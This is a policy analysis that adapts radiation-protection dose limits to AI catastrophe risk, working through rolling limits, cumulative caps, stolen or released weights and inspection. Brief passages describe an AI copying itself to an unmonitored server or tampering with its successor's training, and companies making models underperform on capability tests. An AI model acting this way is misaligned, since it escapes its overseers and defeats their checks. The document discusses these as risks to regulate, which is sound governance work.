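A developer's past risk might still count for other reasons. A society might decide at the outset to accept a total 5% chance of catastrophe for the benefits of advanced AI. If it stops counting each risk once it has survived it, it can accept 1% a year indefinitely, since each new 1% looks as reasonable as the last. Over fifty years, the total risk as estimated at the start would be nearly 40%. Counting the risks it had already survived would keep the society to its original 5% limit.

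But the decision may look wrong later. Once five years have passed safely, refusing a sixth year at 1% gives up that year's benefits without undoing any of the earlier danger. If the benefits justified 1% in the fifth year, they probably justify it in the sixth. Counting survived risk is therefore useful as a commitment for people who expect to be too lenient with each new decision, but it doesn't measure the danger that remains.

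Deterrence is a stronger reason. A developer that takes a risk and avoids catastrophe gains the lead, and if catastrophe follows, there may be no court left to punish it. Any penalty therefore has to be for taking the risk, whatever the outcome, much as the police may charge a drunk driver who gets home safely. But the penalty could be a fine instead of a smaller allowance, and a fine would still let A carry out a project as safe as B's.

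If A's record also shows that it is careless, assessors should raise their risk estimate for its next project. A regulator that both raised the estimate and cut A's allowance because of this carelessness would penalize A twice.

All this assumes that last year's risk is over. The AI Futures Project expects an AI takeover to involve many steps, each giving the AI slightly more power. A model might already have copied itself to a server that nobody monitors, or tampered with the training of its successor. A year without a catastrophe would then be like the years between a radiation dose and a tumour, and part of A's 5% risk would still lie ahead. Gan's model leaves out another kind of delay, because it assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts.

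### Released and stolen weights

Some risks outlast the act that created them. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't recall them. In Gan's terms, the hazard of operating the model continues, but the developer can no longer switch the model off.

A regulator could assign the hazard from all later years to the year of release, just as radiation rules assign a committed dose to the year of intake. For example, a release might add a hazard of 0.0005 in its first year, and the regulator might count 20 years.

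| Change in the yearly hazard | Total hazard charged at release | Probability over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Stays the same | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| Grows by 20% a year | 0.093 | 8.9% |

The first-year hazard is the same in every row, but the highest total is more than 90 times the lowest. Physicists know roughly how fast plutonium leaves the bones, but nobody knows how the danger from a set of model weights will change. It may fall as defences improve, or grow as users connect the model to better tools.

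The main argument for charging the full amount at once, as with plutonium, is that the developer can prevent the harm only before the release. With yearly charges, the developer would face a small charge when making the decision and later ones it could not reduce, and it might close down before most of them came due. The full charge would be uncertain, but that seems better than an accurate charge that comes too late to affect the decision.

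Theft needs different treatment, because the developer does not choose when it happens. The developer can prevent it only while the weights are still on its servers, so the charge should depend on how well it protects them. If there is a 5% chance of theft in a year and a theft would add a total hazard of 0.01, the charge is about 0.0005 for each year the developer keeps the weights. The AI Futures Project warns that short-term risk assessments may miss the harm from stolen models, and that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments. A charge for expected theft would account for that harm, but it would require another uncertain estimate.

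The charge should also cover only the hazard the release adds. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, a second set of weights may add little, and charging both developers in full would count much of the hazard twice. Radiation doses do not overlap like this, since a second milligray deposits as much energy as the first.

Openness may reduce some risks. In Gan's model of three racing companies, if every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and development would take 69 months instead of 18. He notes that real publication is slower and less complete, and that foreign rivals can use the findings. His result concerns shared research rather than model weights, so it offers only limited support for releasing a dangerous model, but it does show that counting only the risk of misuse could leave out a benefit of openness.

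### Correcting past entries

Estimates of AI risk will change as researchers learn more, and a running total contains the old estimates. Suppose an assessor entered a risk of 0.1% for each of three years, and a later study shows that the figure should have been 1%. Correcting the entries raises the total hazard from 0.003 to 0.030. A developer with a cap of 0.02 would then have been in breach for a year, although it stayed under the cap according to every estimate it was given.

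Radiation records mostly avoid this problem because they store doses, not risks. When ICRP sharply raised its estimate of the cancer risk between 1977 and 1990, the limit changed, but a recorded dose of 30 mSv was still 30 mSv. An AI record that holds only probabilities has no quantity that stays fixed when risk estimates change.

*CENTRY* proposes to update its risk estimates continually, which makes sense for the danger a system poses now. But once a past year's risks are over without a catastrophe, the probability that they caused one is zero. A regulator that used all the available evidence would therefore set every such risk to zero and have nothing to add up. Revisions to past estimates have to use better knowledge of how dangerous the work was, while ignoring the fact that it turned out well.

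How the regulator should use the correction depends on whether the danger persists. If a model's weights have been published, a higher estimate means that people face more risk in the years ahead than previously thought, so the regulator needs the new figure. If the risk is over, the correction is mainly useful as a warning about the method. An assessor whose estimates for the last three projects were ten times too low has probably underestimated the risk of the next one as well.

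Punishing the developer for the assessor's mistake would be unfair, unless the developer had withheld evidence. But if regulators never correct old entries, developers have a reason to push for low estimates early. Regulators could reduce both problems by also recording facts that will not change, such as which models a company ran, with how much computing power, for how long and under what monitoring. Later assessors could then recalculate old risks from these records.

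### No second crew

Replacing a radiation worker spreads the risk over more people, but replacing one AI developer with another does not, because the same people are exposed to both. If three companies take turns, each with a total hazard of 0.05, humanity faces a total hazard of 0.15, or a 14% chance of catastrophe, even if every company stays within its own cap.

A limit on each developer's risk is like an emission permit, which restricts one source. An AI counterpart to a worker's dose record would have to cover everyone's exposure to risk from all developers combined, including foreign ones the regulator can't control.

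The numbers from radiation protection do not carry over to AI risk either. Among 1,000 workers who spent a whole career at ICRP's limit, about 36 would die from the radiation. With a 3.6% chance of human extinction, either everyone dies or no one does, and almost none of the people exposed have agreed to the risk or earn anything from it.

The AI Futures Project calls its proposed limit of 1% a month "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A year at 1% a month carries a risk of about 11%. That is more than 1,000 times the yearly limit for core damage at an American reactor, and a reactor accident would do far less harm than an AI catastrophe. The group proposes 1% because it doubts that companies could achieve much less during very rapid progress, whereas ICRP started from the risk it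 considered tolerable.

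## Combining a rolling limit and a cumulative cap on AI risk

Limiting the chance of an AI catastrophe each month controls how fast risk builds up, but the total risk can keep growing as long as development continues. A cumulative cap would limit that total, though a developer could still take all of the allowed risk in the first week. A regulator could use both and add a maximum for any single quarter, much as Germany combines annual, five-year and career limits for radiation workers.

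### Published proposals

No one seems to have published a proposal that combines a rolling limit on AI risk with a cumulative cap. The closest is from the AI Futures Project, which derives an average of roughly 1% a month for each company from a total chance of takeover. It says the limit for a single month should be higher than that average, because the early months would probably be less dangerous than the later ones. ICRP also derived an average from a total and then set a higher maximum, but it limits the average as well, while the AI Futures Project describes a limit only on each month.

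Gan combines his monthly ceiling with a deadline, under which no advance in AI capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline is meant to keep a foreign rival from overtaking, not to limit risk. Together, the ceiling and the deadline do limit total risk, but very loosely.

The AI Futures Project has since become more sceptical of limits on estimated risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the group sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. The three-part rule that follows is based on radiation practice, and none of these writers proposed it.

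### The rule

Divide time into equal periods, such as quarters. Before each period, assessors estimate the hazard $h_t$ that the developer's plans would add. The regulator sets three limits:

- $P$, the single-period maximum;
- $R$, the rolling limit on any $W$ consecutive periods;
- $L$, the cumulative cap on all periods since the start.

The new hazard must not exceed the single-period maximum, what remains of the rolling limit, or what remains of the cumulative cap.

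$$h_t \le \min\left(P,\;\; R - \sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t-1} h_i,\;\; L - \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} h_i\right)$$

Some of the limits may have no effect. The single-period maximum $P$ has no effect if it is at least as large as the rolling limit $R$, because the rolling limit already keeps each period to $R$ or less. The rolling limit has no effect if $R$ is at least $W \times P$, because the other $W-1$ periods in the window can total at most $(W-1)P$, which leaves at least $P$ for the new one.

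The cap has no effect if the activity ends before the other two limits would let the total exceed $L$. Suppose the activity lasts for $q$ full windows and $r$ periods left over. If $R$ lies between $P$ and $W \times P$, the largest possible total is

$$qR + \min(R,\; rP)$$

because each full window can contain $R$, and the leftover periods can contain $R$ or $rP$, whichever is less. A developer can reach this total by repeating the same pattern in every window, with the most hazard at the start. A cap at or above that total never restricts anyone.

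### The rule applied to radiation limits

The table applies these conditions to existing and proposed dose limits, in mSv.

| Rule | One year | Five years | Career | Limit with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP | 50 | 100 | none | none |
| Germany, ordinary work | 20 | 100 | 400 | five-year limit |
| Germany, with permission for higher years | 50 | 100 | 400 | none in a long career |
| NRC proposal, ordinary work | 50 | 250 | none | five-year limit |
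| NRC proposal, extensions | 100 | 250 | none | none |

For a 47-year career, using ICRP's numbers, the formula gives 9 × 100 + 100 = 1,000 mSv, so a lifetime cap of 1,000 mSv would have no effect. Germany's cap of 400 mSv has no effect on careers of 20 years or less, because the other limits already keep the total within 400 mSv.

The NRC's proposal departs from the rule, because its five-year total of 25 rem (250 mSv) appears to restrict extensions but not ordinary work. The most a worker can receive in a year, in rem, is then

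$$\max\bigl(5,\; \min(10,\; 25 - \text{dose in the previous four years})\bigr)$$

This is how the total over five years can reach 35 rem. A rolling limit on AI risk should therefore restrict routine work as well as exceptional projects, or it will not control bursts.

### An invented example for AI

As an illustration, suppose a regulator limits a developer's hazard to 0.1% in any quarter, 0.2% in any twelve months and 1% in total. Hazards this small are almost the same as probabilities, and the full 1% corresponds to a 0.995% chance of catastrophe.

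All three limits have an effect, because the rolling limit of 0.2% is more than one quarter's maximum and less than four times that maximum. If the developer uses the full rolling limit evenly, at 0.05% a quarter, it reaches the cap in five years. At half that rate, it reaches the cap in ten years. The fastest way to reach the cap is to use 0.1% in each of the first two quarters of every year, which takes four and a half years.

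The table follows a developer that has already used 0.75% in total, including 0.03% in each of the last three quarters, and then uses everything the rule allows.

| Quarter | Left under the rolling limit | Left under the cap | Most allowed | Limit that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.25% | 0.10% | quarterly maximum |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0.04% | rolling limit |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.11% | 0.03% | rolling limit |
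| 4 | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.03% | rolling limit |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.05% | cap |
| 6 | 0.09% | 0 | 0 | cap |

If the yearly limit applied to calendar years instead, the developer could use 0.1% in each of the last two quarters of one year and the first two of the next. Each calendar year would stay within 0.2%, but the total over those twelve consecutive months would be 0.4%. Fixed five-year blocks for radiation doses have the same weakness.

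In a country with several developers, the regulator would have to divide these amounts among them.

These limits are extremely strict by the AI Futures Project's estimates. A company that runs a risk of 1% a month would use up the quarterly maximum in three days and the whole cap in a month. The regulator would in effect ban most frontier development until assessors could show that the risk was far lower. That may be the right policy, but a government should adopt it openly rather than through a number that looks like a modest allowance.

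### Why cap the total

The chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe depends on the total hazard, however a developer spreads it over time. If a society will accept only a certain total chance of catastrophe in return for advanced AI, a rolling limit can't enforce that decision. A limit that allows 0.2% a year lets the total reach about 1% after five years and 5% after 25.

Some of the cumulative total will be risk that people have already survived, so the cap is partly a commitment not to be too lenient later, rather than a measure of the remaining danger. A more practical objection is that any steady risk, however small, eventually uses up any cap, so even very safe AI development would have to stop one day.

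But the cap can last indefinitely if the risk falls fast enough. Suppose the developer adds 0.2% in the first year and 20% less in each later year:

$$0.2\% + 0.16\% + 0.128\% + \dots = 1\%$$

Unlike a rolling limit, the cap therefore lets development continue only if safety keeps improving. It is unclear whether a fall of 20% a year is realistic. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual pace cuts all later hazard by about 64%, but increasingly capable models more than cancel this out. At full speed, hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month in a year and a half.

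A regulator could also exclude negligible risks from the count. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death below one in a million per plant-year is "broadly acceptable", according to Ziosi and colleagues. An activity with that yearly risk would take 10,000 years to reach a cumulative risk of 1%. A threshold for catastrophic AI risk would need its own justification, since the possible harm is much greater. It would also have to apply to the combined risk of related activities, or a developer could split one risky project into many exempt ones.

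### Why limit the rate

With only a cap, a developer could use the whole 1% in one quarter. If the estimates are right, the total chance of catastrophe would be the same as if the developer had spread the 1% over five years. The rolling limit matters because the estimates may be wrong.

Suppose the true hazard is ten times the estimate. A developer that uses the entire cap in the first quarter runs a true risk of 9.5%, while one under the rolling limit runs about 2% in the first year. If assessors discover the error at the end of that year, they can correct the recorded risk to 2%, which is twice the cap, and stop the work. If nobody discovers the error, the developer under the rolling limit still reaches 9.5%, but more slowly.

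So the argument works only if someone learns something during the delay. We learn very little about small risks from safe years alone, but we can learn more from research and near misses. In Gan's scenario, a developer that pauses for a year at the start and moves its research computing power to safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half of the knowledge becomes useless by the time AI surpasses the top experts, the reduction is 44 percentage points instead of 60. Both figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements about AI risk, and nobody has measured how well safety research works.

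Gan calculates that if safety research achieves nothing, reserving most computing power for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because development would take longer. This is a good reason to combine a rolling limit with a cumulative cap. The risk from the extra months counts toward the cap, so a developer can't comply indefinitely by doing the same dangerous things more slowly.

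### Why add a quarterly maximum

The quarterly maximum is the hardest of the three limits to justify, because the rolling limit already controls the rate. Some short-period limits in radiation protection have a medical purpose. According to Sobetzko and Maushart, German law limits the womb dose to 2 mSv a month for women who could become pregnant, and the dose to an unborn child to 1 mSv over the whole pregnancy. Presumably the monthly limit protects an embryo before anyone knows about the pregnancy, which a yearly total could not do.

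For AI, the best reason for a quarterly maximum is that it gives people time to notice a problem and stop. Without one, a developer could use the year's 0.2% on one training run before assessors had seen any results. The maximum makes the developer spread the same hazard over at least two quarters, so assessors can review the first half before the second begins. If the true hazard is ten times the estimate, the developer has run a risk of 1% instead of 2% by the time of that review.

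This works only if the review can halt the project. The maximum adds little beyond paperwork if assessors just file a report every three months.

Some risks also can't be spread over time. A developer can pause a long training run for tests, but it can't publish half of a model's weights and observe the effects before publishing the rest. If publication carries a total hazard of 0.15%, a quarterly maximum of 0.1% forbids it, even though the rolling limit would allow it. The stricter result seems reasonable because publication can't be reversed.

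Quarterly reviews could still be far too slow. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the last three months. At the final hazard rate of 1.20 a month, a developer would use up the year's 0.2% allowance in a little over an hour. The regulator therefore has to approve plans in advance, rather than add up the hazard at the end of each quarter, and shorten the periods as models become more dangerous.

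### When the cap runs out

Once the total reaches 1%, the regulator can stop the work, allow it at a reduced rate, grant exceptions or reset the count. The table shows how much hazard each response could add over the next ten years in the invented example.

| Response | Further hazard over ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | whatever existing models add | 1% or more |
| Reduced rate of 0.025% a year | 0.25% | 1.25% |
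| Authorised exceptions | whatever the authority allows | no fixed limit |
| Reset every five years | up to 2% | up to 3% |

Stopping development keeps the total closest to the cap, but models already in use remain hazardous. In Gan's scenario, a developer that pauses after about month 16 of the 18-month full-speed period but keeps running its latest model adds more hazard than its usual level of safety research removes. A late stop must therefore include switching off the most dangerous models. The regulator also has to act before the allowance is used up. If the current models add 0.02% a quarter and the developer needs two quarters to withdraw them safely, new development should stop when the total reaches 0.96%.

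A promise to stop is hard to make credible. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Lifland quotes him as saying Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls on Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. A cap needs legal force because a company can rewrite its own promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

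Even a government may not enforce the cap if it fears a foreign rival. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. A national cap is therefore much more credible if the rival has accepted a similar one.

A reduced rate is easier to enforce because the developer keeps some of its work and income. Germany's yearly allowance for workers past the career cap is one-fortieth of the cap, which for a 1% cap on AI risk would be 0.025% a year. In a related proposal, IFP, an American think tank, suggests that the government give companies incentives to move resources away from automated AI research if that research crosses a risk threshold. However, the total keeps growing under a reduced rate. Retirement limits how much a radiation worker accumulates, but AI development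 has no such end point, and after 40 years at 0.025% the total would double to 2%.

Exceptions make most sense for projects that reduce later hazard. Suppose an existing model adds a hazard of 0.02% every quarter. A safer replacement would add only 0.005% a quarter, but introducing it would add a one-off 0.03%. The replacement saves 0.015% a quarter, so it makes up for its own risk in six months. Refusing it because the cap has been reached would leave people in more danger.

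A regulator could limit exceptions to projects that assessors expect to lower total risk within a year. Without such a test, any developer could argue that it needs an exception because a rival is about to do something worse. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but he supports giving the government power to block dangerous models. Germany's other safeguard, the worker's consent, has no equivalent for AI because a catastrophe would affect everyone.

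Resetting the cumulative total every five years would make the cap pointless in this example, because the rolling limit already keeps the total for any five years within 1%. Resetting it as a reward for avoiding catastrophe would be no better, since a reckless but lucky developer would qualify. If evidence shows that a particular danger was smaller than assessors thought, they can correct that entry and leave the others unchanged.

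The best response is probably for the regulator to stop new development shortly before total risk reaches the cap, let the developer operate its safest existing models at a low fixed rate, and grant exceptions only for projects that reduce the total. The total could still rise above 1%, but a government is more likely to enforce this than a complete shutdown.

### Unused allowance and new developers

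The rolling limit already permits some carry-over. A developer that uses nothing for two quarters can use 0.1% in each of the next two. Unused hazard also remains available under the cumulative cap, so careful developers can continue for longer.

A regulator should not let a developer carry unused allowance beyond the twelve-month window, because the developer could then exceed the rolling limit, for example by using 0.4% after a year of using nothing. The rolling limit exists mainly because risk estimates may be wrong, and a year of low risk from one model doesn't make the estimate for a stronger model more reliable.

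Growing computing power adds to the danger. In Gan's scenario it quadruples in a year, so a developer could advance much faster after a quiet year than before it. However, Gan finds that a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the developer then spends less time with each dangerous model. This assumes that advancing faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, which seems optimistic.

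Unused allowance doesn't justify a risk either. *CENTRY* requires an organisation to check that a use is legal before it sets a risk budget. A regulator should likewise ask whether a project's benefits justify its hazard, even if the developer has plenty of allowance left.

A new developer has an empty record, so the rolling limit would let it use 0.2% in its first two quarters, when assessors know least about it. Interim limits like those for new factories would prevent this, for example a total of 0.05% for the first quarter, 0.1% for the first two and 0.15% for the first three. A company that was already developing AI when the rule took effect should instead start with the estimated hazard from its previous twelve months. The record should also follow the models and the people who build them, so that a developer can't get a new allowance by moving its work to a new subsidiary.

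### What an inspector can check

Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce different limits on AI development. A regulator enforcing a hazard ceiling needs to know the hazard itself, which outside assessors have to estimate, while one enforcing a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research needs to know only which models they use. American air regulators preferred limits on operating hours to limits on tons emitted for a similar reason.

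A regulator could keep its limits in terms of hazard but translate them into conditions that an inspector can check. Assessors would set a charge for each activity in advance, and inspectors would record what the developer did. The charges in this table are again invented.

| Activity | Hazard charged |
|---|---|
| Operating the strongest model for a quarter, with working monitoring | 0.02% |
| Operating it for a quarter without monitoring | 0.11% |
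| Training a stronger model | 0.05% |
| Releasing a model to customers | 0.03% |

A developer that operates a monitored model, trains a successor and releases a model to customers in the same quarter uses exactly 0.1%. If the monitoring fails for one of the three months, the charge for operation rises from 0.02% to 0.05%, and the total of 0.13% exceeds the quarterly maximum. When records are missing, the inspector should apply the higher charge, just as EPA assumes that a source operates at full capacity when its permit contains no enforceable limit on that capacity.

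Existing policies contain some of what a combined limit would need. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes policies that require a developer to meet further conditions before it deploys or continues training a model with a dangerous capability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* connects such conditions to a numerical risk limit. In its fictional example, the chance of large economic damage must stay within 1% a year, so a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must have a specified level of security. An inspector can check the score and the security, but has to trust the experts who say that these conditions correspond to a 1% risk.

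Vague conditions are much less useful because they give an inspector nothing to count. For example, one company's policy refers to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

A condition can also be easy to check and have little effect. Lifland reports that delaying the main stage of a model's training by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to his group's model. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group expects a longer delay from making a company wait before it uses each new model to improve its successors. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would delay it by about two months. An inspector could verify any of these measures by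 checking dates in the company's records, so ease of checking doesn't help much in choosing between them.

Developers will also look for activities that don't count toward the limits. The AI Futures Project warns that during a pause in training, companies might generate data to use once the pause ends. They might also make their models deliberately underperform on capability tests, although the group thinks auditors could probably detect this. Assessors would need to review how much risk they assign to each activity at least every quarter, because that risk rises as models improve and falls as safeguards improve.

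The inspectors could be outside evaluators embedded in the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends extending their role to the security of model weights and to any future commitments on the pace of development. If a company's board failed to deal with a serious concern, the evaluators would take it to the government. Under a cumulative cap, however, they should report the running total to the government routinely, because a board that learns its company has almost no allowance left has a strong reason to dispute the figures before anyone else sees them.
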